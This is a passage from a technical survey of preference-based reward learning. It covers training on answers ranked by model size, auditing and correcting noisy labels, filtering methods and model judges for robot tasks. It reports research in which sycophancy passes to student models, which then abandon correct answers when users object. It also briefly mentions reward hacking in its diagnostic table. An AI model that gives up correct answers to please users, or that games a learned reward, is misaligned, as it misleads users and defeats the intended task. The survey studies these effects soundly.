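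The main experiment starts from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8B model trained to follow instructions but not on preference data. Its developers built their preference data from the answers of much stronger models and used GPT-4o to choose the best. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts from that data and replaced the answers and labels. The table gives averages over 11 standard tests.

| Preference data | Score of the model writing preferred answers | Student's score |
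|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best size-ordered pair matched the original data, whose GPT-4o labels alone cost about $10,000. But the Qwen 3B model, though weak on average, scored 63.1 on the MATH test, twice the student's 31.2, so the student could learn from better answers there. The Llama pair gives clearer evidence on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, because the student's score rose from 76.0 to 81.5 even though the model that wrote the preferred answers scored only 75.7.

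GPT-4o's labels for the best set agreed with the size order on 80.5% of pairs, and training on them gave 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size order. The size order can be less accurate on answers with a checkable result. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, the larger model was right 6 to 8 percentage points more often on reasoning tasks. Given the share of pairs in which only one answer was correct, this implies that the larger model gave the correct answer in about 63–72% of those pairs.

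Geng's team also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. The student model's score rose with the gap in answer quality until the gap reached about 0.55 on a 5-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. The team suggests that both answers in these pairs were far better than the student's own, so pushing it away from the rejected answers taught it to avoid good behaviour.

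To explain why weak models can help, they analyse a simple classifier whose settings form a direction in space. A model's accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between its direction and the correct one, where 1 is perfect. Preferring one weak model's labels to another's moves the student along the difference between their directions. If the cosines are 0.3 and 0.1, that difference still points partly the right way. A student with a cosine of α can improve if

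(0.3 − 0.1)(1 − α²) > α × overlap

where the overlap measures how far the difference also points towards the student's existing errors. For a student at 0.8, it must be below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually tiny. The weak point is the word "unrelated". The proof covers most possible pairs of models, but real language models learn from similar text and may share their mistakes.

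The rule also works for mathematical reasoning. Lee and colleagues trained one student to prefer a 7B model's answers to a 3B model's, and another on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, ranked by a checker. Both students improved on the starting model and did about equally well. But the rule doesn't work with every pair of models. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports that a 7B-over-3B pair trained to use a search engine lowered a student's score by 1.3 points on questions requiring several facts.

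### Open models trained on size-ordered pairs

At least two openly documented model families from 2025 use this ranking, and both prefer answers from Qwen3-32B to answers from Qwen3-0.6B. One is Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), a 3B model that can either answer at once or reason at length first. Its developers used these preferences to train the reasoning mode with a variant of DPO, and used the Tülu 3 data for the other mode.

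The Olmo 3 developers chose the same two models for Olmo 3 Think, their reasoning model. Imitating more answers from Qwen3-32B made the model worse, so they paired those answers with much weaker ones. In the 7B version, preference training raised the score on a coding test from 67.8 to 75.1 and on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 69.6 to 74.6, but lowered the score on MATH from 94.4 to 92.4. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, they added pairs ranked by a language model and limited the difference in length between paired answers to 100 tokens.

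### What the student learns besides quality

If one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the first model's probability of writing a given answer and the second's. Any trait more common in the first model's answers can therefore raise the reward, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

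Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single habit predicts the label. If the larger model shows it in a share a of its answers and the smaller one in a share b, guessing from the habit alone is right with probability

½ + ½ |a − b|

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, bullet points alone are enough to tell which model wrote which answer in 75% of pairs, guessing when both answers or neither have them. More data from the same two models does not lower that figure. Length was an even better clue in practice. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, with a median difference of 510 characters. In a comparison set where a language model had judged answers from many models, the preferred answer was longer in only 55% of pairs. In one pair of OLMo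 2 models, neither model tended to write the longer answer, but formatting alone was still enough to tell many of their answers apart.

The team trained six models separately on the judged set and on the Qwen3 pairs, using the same prompts. The judged set improved the average score of all six. The Qwen3 pairs made half of them worse and helped the rest much less or not at all. In a separate test with a 1B OLMo 2 model, the judged set raised the average score by 4.8 points, while size-ordered pairs lowered it by a mean of 0.1.

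This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' results, including their own test on a 7B OLMo 2 model, which scored 55.0 after training on size-ordered pairs and 54.8 after training on the developers' judged data. The two teams used different students and mostly different pairs of models, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflict. A wide gap in size can't be the whole explanation, because many of the pairs with the widest gaps in Geng and colleagues' tests did well.

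Sycophancy can pass to the student in the same way. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that they could all answer correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 ways. The 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model abandoned its correct answer in 12% of cases before preference training and 32% after. The next table shows the results of training on only the size-ordered part of the data.

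| Training | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B preferred to Qwen3-0.6B | 35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B preferred to Qwen3-32B | 0.6% |

Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of their rates predicted the student's rate well (R² = 0.76). Larger models tended to give in more often, so the correlation may partly reflect differences other than sycophancy that also grow with size.

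The mechanism described by Shapira and colleagues doesn't explain this case, because the labels did not favour agreement. Preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user about equally often, in 5.9% and 6.4% of cases. When only one of the two endorsed a false claim, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible barely changed the result. An engineer reading such a dataset would find nothing obviously wrong with it, so testing the two models that generated it is a better check.

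Drawing answers from more models makes these habits less useful as clues, because the same habit then appears in both preferred and rejected answers. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their test scores and always preferred the answer from the higher tier. Compared with using single pairs of models, this raised the average gain from 0.55% to 1.45% for one student and from 0.82% to 2.00% for another. A third improved slightly and a fourth did not. All four gained much less than they had from the judged data.

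## Measuring how accurate a ranking is and how much error the reward tolerates

Rankings from crowd workers, noise levels, timestamps and model sizes all put some pairs in the wrong order. An engineer can estimate how many by checking a sample of the labels before training. Where the errors fall also matters, because reward learning can tolerate many scattered errors but still fail because of a few that recur.

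### Auditing a source before training

1. Draw pairs at random from those the reward network will train on.
2. Get a trusted label for each pair. This is the true return if there is one, and otherwise the judgment of a careful expert who hasn't seen the source's answer.
3. Compute the ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the source agrees with the trusted label. Count ties and refusals separately.
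4. Break the errors down by kind of behaviour. Group the pairs by what they show, such as falls, pauses or collisions, and by how far apart the two items are, then compute the accuracy of each group.

Suppose the source agrees with the trusted label on 80 of 100 independent pairs. Its accuracy is 80%, with a 95% interval of

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.80 ± 0.08

or about 72 to 88%. With 400 pairs, the interval narrows to about 76 to 84%.

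Pairs from the same ranking are not independent if they share a game. Twelve ranked games give 66 pairs, but each game appears in 11 of them, so one misplaced game can produce many errors at once. Only six pairs can be drawn from 12 games without using a game twice, and 100 such pairs require 200 trajectories.

The fourth step can reverse the verdict. Suppose that in 20 of the 100 pairs, exactly one clip shows the robot falling over. The source is right on 76 of the other 80 pairs (95%) but on only 4 of these 20. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but it usually ranks the clip with the fall higher. Twenty pairs are enough to show this, because the 95% interval for 4 out of 20 is about 8 to 42%, all below the 50% expected from guessing.

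A source can look more accurate on random pairs than it will be in training. Engineers often ask judges about pairs on which several reward networks disagree. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from imperfect judges, that this method selects more near-ties than random choice does. An engineer who plans to choose pairs this way should audit the source on pairs chosen the same way.

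### When no true return exists

When the true return is unavailable, two experts can label the same pairs separately to help estimate a ranking source's accuracy. If they agree on 90% of pairs, and make mistakes independently and equally often, each labels about 95% of pairs correctly. A ranking source that agrees with one expert on 80% of pairs is then right on about 84%, because some of the disagreements are the expert's mistakes. But if the source and the expert misread the same behaviour, this estimate is too high.

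The engineer can also add pairs with an obvious order, such as a clip of a robot delivering a cup and a clip of it dropping the cup. These pairs test only for mistakes the engineer thought of. Showing a judge the same pair twice, with the sides swapped, reveals careless answers but not a consistent preference for the wrong clip.

The reference used to measure accuracy may itself be questionable. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a simulated robot learning to backflip. The students knew only the goal. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward that experts had written for the task, but 100 of the answers were enough for the team's method to teach the robot consecutive backflips. Either the method tolerated many errors, or some of the answers that contradicted the reward were reasonable opinions about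 which failed backflip was better. Careful judges who compare short clips by regret will also contradict rankings based on return.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked human labels on two datasets of a simulated hand manipulating a pen and found that 60% and 55% of them contradicted the true reward. The paper calls this noise, but random guessing would contradict the reward only about 50% of the time. If the samples are large, a rate of 60% suggests that the judges consistently misread the clips or wanted something else. Either way, the engineer should look at the disputed pairs before collecting more labels.

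### Random errors shrink the margin

If a judge's finger slips on a share e of all answers, whatever the clips show, a true preference probability P appears in the data as

(1 − e)P + e(1 − P)

With 10% of labels flipped, a 0.95 probability that one clip is preferred to another becomes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. That clip is still preferred, but under the Bradley-Terry model the apparent gap between the two clips' total rewards shrinks from 2.94 to 1.82. If a fraction e of labels is flipped, finding out which of two similar clips people prefer takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, as shown in the last column of the table.

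| Labels flipped | Observed share when P = 0.95 | Apparent gap | Labels needed for a close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 1.82 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.77 | 1.21 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.59 | 0.36 | 25 times |

More labels can therefore make up for random errors until the error rate gets close to 50%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of which contained errors. The results still followed the trend predicted by the paper's theory, though less tightly. The errors came from the Bradley-Terry model, so they were mostly on close pairs, where they do the least harm.

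An engineer who knows the error rate can build it into the loss. To allow for judges who answer at random 10% of the time, Christiano's team and Ibarz and colleagues replaced the network's predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05 when they computed the loss. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the formula corresponds to flipping 5% of labels. If the engineer audits the labels and finds that 10% are flipped, the matching formula is 0.8P + 0.1, which turns a predicted probability of 0.95 into the observed 0.86. The network can then fit the data while keeping the true gap.

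Label smoothing looks similar, but it changes the label from 1 to 0.95 and leaves the prediction unchanged. This shrinks the apparent gap further, and the loss on a wrong label can still grow without limit. Lee and colleagues found that it barely helped with 10% of labels flipped, and Cheng and colleagues found that it almost always failed with 30%. Neither group tested the original correction, so their results are not evidence against it.

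*Robust DPO* uses another correction for language models, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026):

[(1 − e) × loss with the given label − e × loss with the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

When the error rate e is 10%, the given label has a weight of 1.125 and the opposite label has a weight of −0.125. The weighted loss equals, on average, the loss on error-free labels. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero. The guide suggests that error rates of 5–20% cover most real annotation, but the rates in the backflip and pen audits are well above that range.

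### More labels confirm a systematic error

None of these corrections works if the errors depend on the behaviour. Suppose judges prefer a smooth failure to a clumsy success 70% of the time. An engineer can estimate that figure to within about 9 percentage points from 100 labels, and to within 1 point from 10,000. The extra labels only give the network stronger evidence for the wrong order.

The source in the audit example had an overall error rate of 20%, but the rate was 5% on most pairs and 80% on pairs with a fall. Applying the formula for 20% random flips would make the network too confident about most pairs and leave the pairs with a fall in the wrong order. Changing the labels themselves helps, for example by using a better camera angle, a clearer instruction or a different source for falls.

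### How much error it took to do harm

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on the nine weakest Hopper demonstrations. They sorted the demonstrations by true return, swapped random neighbours in the list, and counted how many of the 36 pairs ended up in the wrong order. Over nine runs at each error level, performance declined gradually, and T-REX tolerated about 15% wrong pairs, or five or six of the 36. Because they only swapped neighbours, most of the wrong pairs probably contained demonstrations of similar quality, so the 15% figure doesn't apply to a source that confuses good runs with terrible ones. In several Atari games, T-REX tolerated crowd rankings with error rates above 15%.

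Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of their annotators' 5–10% error rate by adding mistakes to an oracle's 6,800 labels. The harm was minor in most games but serious in Montezuma's Revenge. Their paper doesn't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that both clips score zero in most pairs from that game, so only a few labels show what earns points, and the agent learns poorly if many of those are wrong. Noisy labels also made it more common for the score to drop for a while as the predicted reward rose.

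The choice of model can matter more than the accuracy of the labels. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) used tasks where the reward depends on earlier events, such as whether the agent has picked up a key. It trained networks on the returns of whole trajectories and swapped up to half of these returns between trajectories. The damage varied by task. With fewer than 30% of the labels swapped, the best network, which has a memory, still did better on all but one measure than a network without memory trained on perfect labels.

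### Six kinds of scripted teacher

People make several kinds of mistake, so Lee and colleagues wrote a scripted teacher with adjustable faults. It answers a query in four steps.

1. If both clips have a return below a threshold, it skips the query.
2. If the two returns are nearly equal, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a clip using the Bradley-Terry formula. One setting controls how random the choice is, and another gives less weight to the earlier part of each clip.
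4. With a fixed probability, it reverses its answer.

Of the six teachers in *B-Pref*, the oracle always prefers the clip with the higher return. Each of the other five changes one thing. One chooses at random according to the formula, one reverses 10% of its answers, one skips weak pairs, one declares ties, and one gives later steps more weight. This last teacher multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip, so the last 20 steps of a 50-step clip carry 88% of the weight. The thresholds for skips and ties rise as the agent improves. If an agent averages 500 points over 1,000 steps, the threshold for a 50-step clip is 2.5 points.

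The team tested two learning algorithms on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. One algorithm, PEBBLE, first explores without any reward, then updates the rewards in its stored experience whenever the reward network changes. Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, ties and skips, but often did badly with random choice or reversed answers. On the four-legged Quadruped, ties and skips worked better than the oracle's perfect labels.

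Cheng and colleagues later tested PEBBLE with four of the teachers. The table shows average returns for the two robots and success rates for the two arm tasks, over five runs.

| Task | Oracle | Ties | Skips | Short memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 ± 44 | 931 ± 18 | 904 ± 27 | 763 ± 166 |
| Quadruped | 620 ± 194 | 743 ± 107 | 776 ± 66 | 623 ± 200 |
| Press a button | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
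| Hammer a nail | 37% ± 45 | 53% ± 34 | 55% ± 34 | 48% ± 40 |

Ties and skips again beat perfect labels on Quadruped, and also on Walker and the hammer task, although the runs varied a lot. A tie may help because it stops the network from exaggerating a tiny difference. But with another algorithm, MRN, perfect labels gave the best average on both Quadruped and the hammer task.

Reversed answers did more damage to PEBBLE, whose return on Walker was 749 with 10% of answers reversed and 431 with 30%, even though it had twice as many labels in the second case. These reversals affected obvious pairs as often as close ones, unlike the swaps in the T-REX experiment.

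### Filtering out bad labels

RIME, the method from the backflip study, assumes that a network learns general patterns before it memorises individual mistakes. A label that the network finds very unlikely is therefore probably wrong. RIME keeps labels whose loss is below a threshold, reverses those whose loss is above 6.9, and leaves out the rest. A loss of 6.9 means that the network gives the labelled order a probability of only 0.1%. The lower threshold is

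−ln ρ + 0.5ρ + βs

where ρ is the largest loss among the labels it trusted in the last update, s is the spread of the losses, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training so that the filter becomes stricter. If ρ is 0.2, s is 0.3 and β is 1, the threshold is 2.0. RIME then keeps any label to which the network gives a probability of at least 13%. Because an untrained network can't judge labels, RIME first trains it to predict a bonus for exploring.

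The next table shows how RIME performed with random errors. The first three columns of results use the same number of labels for each task.

| Task | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Press a button | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

With the larger number of labels and 30% errors, PEBBLE without a filter reached 431, 125 and 22% on the three tasks. Dropping the labels with the largest losses, up to 30% of the total, raised these results to 572, 295 and 74%. This much simpler rule came close to RIME on two of the tasks.

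A single network that selects its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three networks, each of which passes the 60% of labels with the lowest loss to the next one. With 40% of labels wrong in the hammer task, about 80% of the selected labels were right. Out of every 100 labels, the method therefore removes about 28 of the 40 wrong ones and loses about 12 of the 60 right ones. In the button task, also with 40% of labels wrong, PEBBLE failed completely. The three networks raised success to about 40%, and adding one expert demonstration raised it to about 90%.

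All these filters rely on wrong labels standing out. In the audit example, the source ranked the fall higher in 80% of the relevant pairs, so a network trained on its labels would learn to reward falling. The correct 20% would then have the highest losses, and the filters would remove or reverse them.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME with errors that occur in particular kinds of pairs. The table gives average returns over five runs.

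| Where the errors fall | HalfCheetah, 10% wrong | HalfCheetah, 40% wrong | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 652 | 309 | 848 | 120 |
| Clips that look alike | 585 | 270 | 777 | 360 |
| Close predicted totals | 550 | 2 | 918 | 113 |
| Both combined | 562 | 0 | 762 | 170 |

At a 40% error rate, the agent learned nothing in HalfCheetah when the errors fell on pairs with close predicted totals. In Walker, errors on similar clips did less harm than random ones, probably because similar clips earn similar rewards. The test with close totals is harsher than real confusion because the scripted teacher always got the closest pairs wrong, while a confused person would get about half of them right. Algorithms with no filter often did as well as RIME or better, and RIME was the best of the four algorithms in only 6% of the HalfCheetah cases.

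In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) look for unreliable annotators instead of unreliable labels. Their method multiplies the gap between two clips' total rewards by a trust value for each annotator, which it learns along with the reward. For a gap of 2, the model predicts that an annotator with a trust of 1 picks the better clip 88% of the time, compared with 50% for a trust of 0 and 12% for a trust of −1. The method can therefore learn from an annotator who consistently gives reversed answers. It needs most annotators to be reliable, because reversing the signs of the reward and all the trust values fits the labels equally well. It also can't correct a mistake that most annotators share about one kind of behaviour.

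Other recent methods change the reward model. *PrefMoE* (2026) combines several reward networks and weights them differently for each trajectory, so that inconsistent labels don't all have to fit one network. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) rewards behaviour for resembling the clips that people preferred. Its rewards correlated better with the true reward than those of competing methods across a range of error rates. Most of these tests use one kind of error at a time. To test PREC, the method for grouping users with similar tastes, Kim and colleagues instead drew each error at random from five *B-Pref* types, so one simulated user could make all five.

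### Reading a plot of predicted against true return

After training the reward network, an engineer can check it by plotting each trajectory's predicted total reward against its true return. If the reward is right, the points lie on a rising straight line. The slope and height of the line don't matter, since the scale of a learned reward is arbitrary.

| What the plot shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
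| A rising band with scatter on both sides | Random errors, or too few labels |
| One kind of behaviour well above or below the band | A systematic error about that behaviour |
| A rising curve instead of a line | The right order but the wrong sizes of gap |
| A rise that stops beyond the best demonstration | A reward that doesn't extrapolate |
| Points at the top left | Reward hacking |
| A vertical column of points | Trajectories that tie on true return but differ in predicted reward |

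Unless the engineer colours the points by behaviour, a group with systematic errors can look like ordinary scatter. The plot should also include trajectories better than the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues included such trajectories for T-REX and found that predicted and true returns kept rising together in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The relationship was weaker in Pong, Hero and Q\*bert.

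How well a learned reward matches the game score also depends on the length of the stretch. Ibarz and colleagues plotted total learned reward against total score over 25 and 1,000 steps. In Q\*bert, the reward learned from people didn't distinguish 25-step stretches where the agent covered one tile from those where it covered two, but it matched the score well over 1,000 steps. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the rewards learned from people didn't match the score. The plot alone can't show how much of the mismatch comes from random mistakes and how much from different aims, such as the annotators' dislike of deaths in Montezuma's Revenge.

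If the true return has several parts, the engineer can make a plot for each one. Early and colleagues did something similar with the scores of agents trained to land a spacecraft, take off again and hover. Agents trained with each of three reward models learned to stay on the landing pad, but only one model's agents reliably learned to hover. The total score would have shown that the other two models were worse, but not that hovering was the problem.

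Points appear at the top left only if the plot includes trajectories from a policy trained on the learned reward. In the experiments by Tien and colleagues, a reward that ordered 97% of held-out pairs correctly could still produce a policy that failed. Before relying on the reward, an engineer should therefore train a policy briefly, add its trajectories to the plot and label some of them. If the true return is unavailable, expert ratings can replace it on the horizontal axis.

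## Combining sources and using models as judges

An engineer often has several ranking sources, and each tends to fail on different pairs. Ibarz and colleagues combined two sources by training one network on both an oracle's comparisons and automatic labels that favoured an expert. Later methods require different decisions. An engineer who corrects a heuristic reward with comparisons has to decide how far the comparisons can overrule it. One who trains a single network on several kinds of label has to decide which recordings get which label, and one who has a pretrained model answer most of the queries has to decide which ones go to people.

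### Correcting a heuristic reward

Engineers can often write down part of a reward, such as the distance between a robot's hand and the object it should move. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep such a guess fixed, call it the prior, and add a learned correction:

reward(s, a) = prior(s, a) + correction(s, a, prior(s, a))

The prior is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correction is limited to between −1 and 1. Training adjusts only the correction, so that the sum of the prior and the correction fits the comparisons under the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The limit determines how far people can overrule the prior. If the prior rates one step 1.5 above another, the correction can reverse their order by adding −1 to the first and 1 to the second. If the gap is more than 2, no number of comparisons can reverse the order.

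The team tried priors written by hand, written as program code by GPT-5, and learned from demonstrations. With a scripted teacher's labels, the handwritten priors alone led to at most 60% success, but adding the correction raised this to 100%. Even a prior with its sign reversed led to 100% success, because the correction network receives the prior as an input and can learn that low values are good. In a button-pressing task, an imitation reward learned from demonstrations led to 100% success when used as a fixed prior, but success stalled at 20% when the team instead continued training the reward network on comparisons.

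The next table shows success rates in the button task with labels from two of the faulty *B-Pref* teachers.

| Reward | Random choice | 10% reversed | 15% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| With handwritten prior | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| With prior written by GPT-5 | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| With imitation prior | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The random-choice results come from a different learning algorithm and a shorter training run, so only comparisons within a column are fair. A prior helped in every column, presumably because wrong labels can't change it. But label accuracy still mattered, since raising the share of reversed answers from 10% to 15% cut success with the handwritten prior by more than half.

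Cao and colleagues also tested the method with five volunteers and a budget of 400 queries on a simulated arm that had to open a window. The volunteers answered 20 queries every 10,000 training steps and had to avoid ties. With hand-to-object distance as the prior, the arm learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE, the standard method without a prior. However, the screen showed each clip's true return as a "soft reference", so the volunteers' labels were not independent of it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people follow the return more often when they can see it. The test therefore shows that the method can work with few labels from people who can see the return, but it is weak evidence that the method would work on tasks where no true return is available.

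An engineer can also use the heuristic reward only at the start. In *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent first trains on a reward that a vision-language model wrote as code. Once the agent stops improving on that reward, it switches to one learned from comparisons. Errors in the heuristic then can't remain in the final reward, but the heuristic also no longer protects against wrong labels.

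### Using failed attempts alongside time labels

Time labels give every frame of a successful recording a progress score, but they don't suit failed attempts. A failed attempt still ranks below a successful one, though, and Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, use this to learn from both. Their dataset contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. They create comparisons without annotators, using three rules:

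- A successful attempt beats a failed attempt at the same task.
- A recording of the requested task beats a recording of another task, and the other recording gets a progress label of 0.
- A successful recording beats an edited copy in which part of the video runs backwards.

The network takes eight frames from each recording, so it can't use length as a clue. One output predicts progress at each frame, another predicts whether the task is complete, and a third predicts which of two recordings is better. Training minimises the sum of the three losses. The reward comes from the progress output, so the comparisons can affect the reward only through the parts of the network that the outputs share.

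The team trained versions of the model with and without these comparisons. The table shows how well each version's scores matched frame order in successful recordings, and how well its final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. The ranking measure is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Training labels | Frame order, simulated tasks | Ranking, simulated tasks | Frame order, new real scenes | Ranking, new real scenes |
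|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Time and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Time and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

On the new scenes, the match with frame order hardly changed, while τ rose from 0.31 to 0.64. If there are no ties, this means the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 66% to 82%. Much of the improvement came from edited videos and recordings of other tasks, before the team added any failed attempts.

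RoboReward-4B, a model that grades progress from 1 to 5, scored 0.50 on the same scenes. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so most of its advantage came from the larger dataset. On a real arm, Robometer's rewards raised an existing policy's success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward's. RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object. Each model's output also determined when an attempt had succeeded and should end, so better stopping may explain part of the difference.

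The comparisons also helped when the team trained policies in simulation, but they tested this on only two tasks, and Nie and colleagues found no such benefit in their own test. Comparisons may therefore mainly help to recognise failed attempts.

### Turning rewards into preferences

An engineer can combine numerical feedback with comparisons by converting the numbers into comparisons. The Dual-Feedback Actor, which Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, does this during training. For a stored state, it compares the agent's action there with its action in the most similar other state, and marks the one with the higher estimated return as preferred.

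These comparisons train the policy directly, without a separate reward network. If π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, the model of a preference is

P(a over b) = π(a|s)^α / (π(a|s)^α + π(b|s)^α)

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, this gives 75% when α is 1 and 90% when α is 2. Training makes the preferred actions more likely. Human comparisons between actions use the same formula, and comparisons between trajectories use the product of the action probabilities.

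On six control tasks, the method trained on generated preferences matched or beat soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from numerical rewards. In a grid world with randomness, it learned from partly synthetic preferences and outperformed methods that first fit a reward. Each test used one kind of feedback, so the results don't show what happens when human preferences conflict with the numerical reward.

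Generated preferences contain no information that the numerical reward lacks, and like an oracle's labels, they don't record the size of the differences. Khorasani and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the same policy as SAC if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the less valuable action is sometimes preferred. The proof doesn't apply directly to their generated labels, which always favour the action with the higher estimated value.

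### A model in place of the annotator

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, replaced human judges with a vision-language model. The engineer writes only a short description of the goal.

1. The program draws two images at random from the agent's recent behaviour.
2. The model describes how well each image meets the goal and compares them.
3. The program gives this analysis back to the model and asks for a label: first, second or no difference.
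4. It discards pairs labelled "no difference" and fits a reward to the rest.

Asking the model for its analysis before the label improved results in three of the four tasks tested. Asking it for a score between 0 and 1 instead of a comparison did worse in all seven tasks. In the drawer-opening task, most images scored 0, and the reward network learned to predict 0 everywhere.

Agents trained on the model's labels did as well as or better than agents trained on true-return labels in six of the seven tasks, with cloth folding as the exception. In a task where a robot sweeps a cube into a hole, the model's labels led to better results than true-return labels. The team suspects this is because the benchmark's reward function also rewards grasping the cube, which the task doesn't need.

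To measure the labels' accuracy, the team divided the pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differed in true progress. As the difference grew, the share of correct labels generally rose, while the shares of wrong and undecided labels fell. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones in every task. However, the simulator hid the arm in the three robot-arm tasks, which helped the model focus on the object.

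Wu and colleagues got weaker results with RL-VLM-F. Agents trained with it averaged 65% success over six tasks, but only 11% at opening a drawer. SPEAR reached 88% on average and 87% on the drawer. The gap may partly reflect differences in the models, images and training budgets.

The best judge also varies by task. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 image pairs per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right more than 70% of the time in every task. Phi-3.5-Vision, a much smaller model, reached 90% on two Minecraft tasks but was not reliable in general. Newer models should do better, but an engineer still needs to check the chosen model on the specific task.

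### Which errors these judges share with people

People and models both struggle to rank clips that look alike. Such clips are most common early in training, when the agent moves almost at random and every clip shows much the same failure. People and models also struggle when the camera can't show what matters. In *PRISM* (2025), a model's labels became more accurate as the number of camera views increased, and four views were enough to learn a useful reward.

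People and models can both answer "can't tell" when they can't see the outcome, but models don't always do so when they should. In *DAPPER* (2025), GPT-5 was right on only about 60% of pairs that were hard to distinguish, and often picked a side instead of answering that it couldn't decide. None of the 27 reward models in the survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues indicated when the decisive camera view was missing.

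Wu and colleagues observed two other errors with RL-VLM-F's prompt. The model often favoured the second clip, and it sometimes attributed details of one clip to the other. They reduced both errors by having the model analyse each clip separately before comparing them, and by telling it to abstain when the evidence was weak. An engineer can also ask twice with the order swapped and discard contradictory answers. But asking one model repeatedly is less useful than asking several people, because the model may misread the clips in the same way each time.

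Abstentions can use up much of the query budget. SPEAR therefore trains a small network to predict the probability that the model will answer, and multiplies it by the information expected from the answer. For example, SPEAR would choose a pair with an expected information of 0.3 and a 90% chance of an answer, which scores 0.27, over a pair with 0.6 and a 20% chance, which scores 0.12. This lowered the abstention rate to 29.6%, compared with 55.5% for RL-VLM-F.

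Avoiding hard pairs could also leave out distinctions that the reward needs to capture. In the experiment by Bakshi and Bose, the drawer stayed shut when the reward was trained only on pairs that a person had been able to decide. SPEAR succeeded with its own drawer, so this doesn't always happen. One difference is that SPEAR keeps labelling new behaviour during training, so later pairs can cover distinctions that earlier ones missed.

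### Two judges with different inputs

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses two model judges. One receives selected frames from each trajectory, and the other receives the robot's recorded positions and actions as text. Three cases from a door-opening task show why using both might help. In the first, two failed attempts ended in similar positions. The image judge couldn't rank them, but the text judge ranked the one that had moved steadily towards the handle higher. In the second, the text judge didn't detect that one gripper had touched the hinge side of the door instead of the handle, which was visible in the images. In the third, only one attempt opened the door, but the text judge judged that both had.

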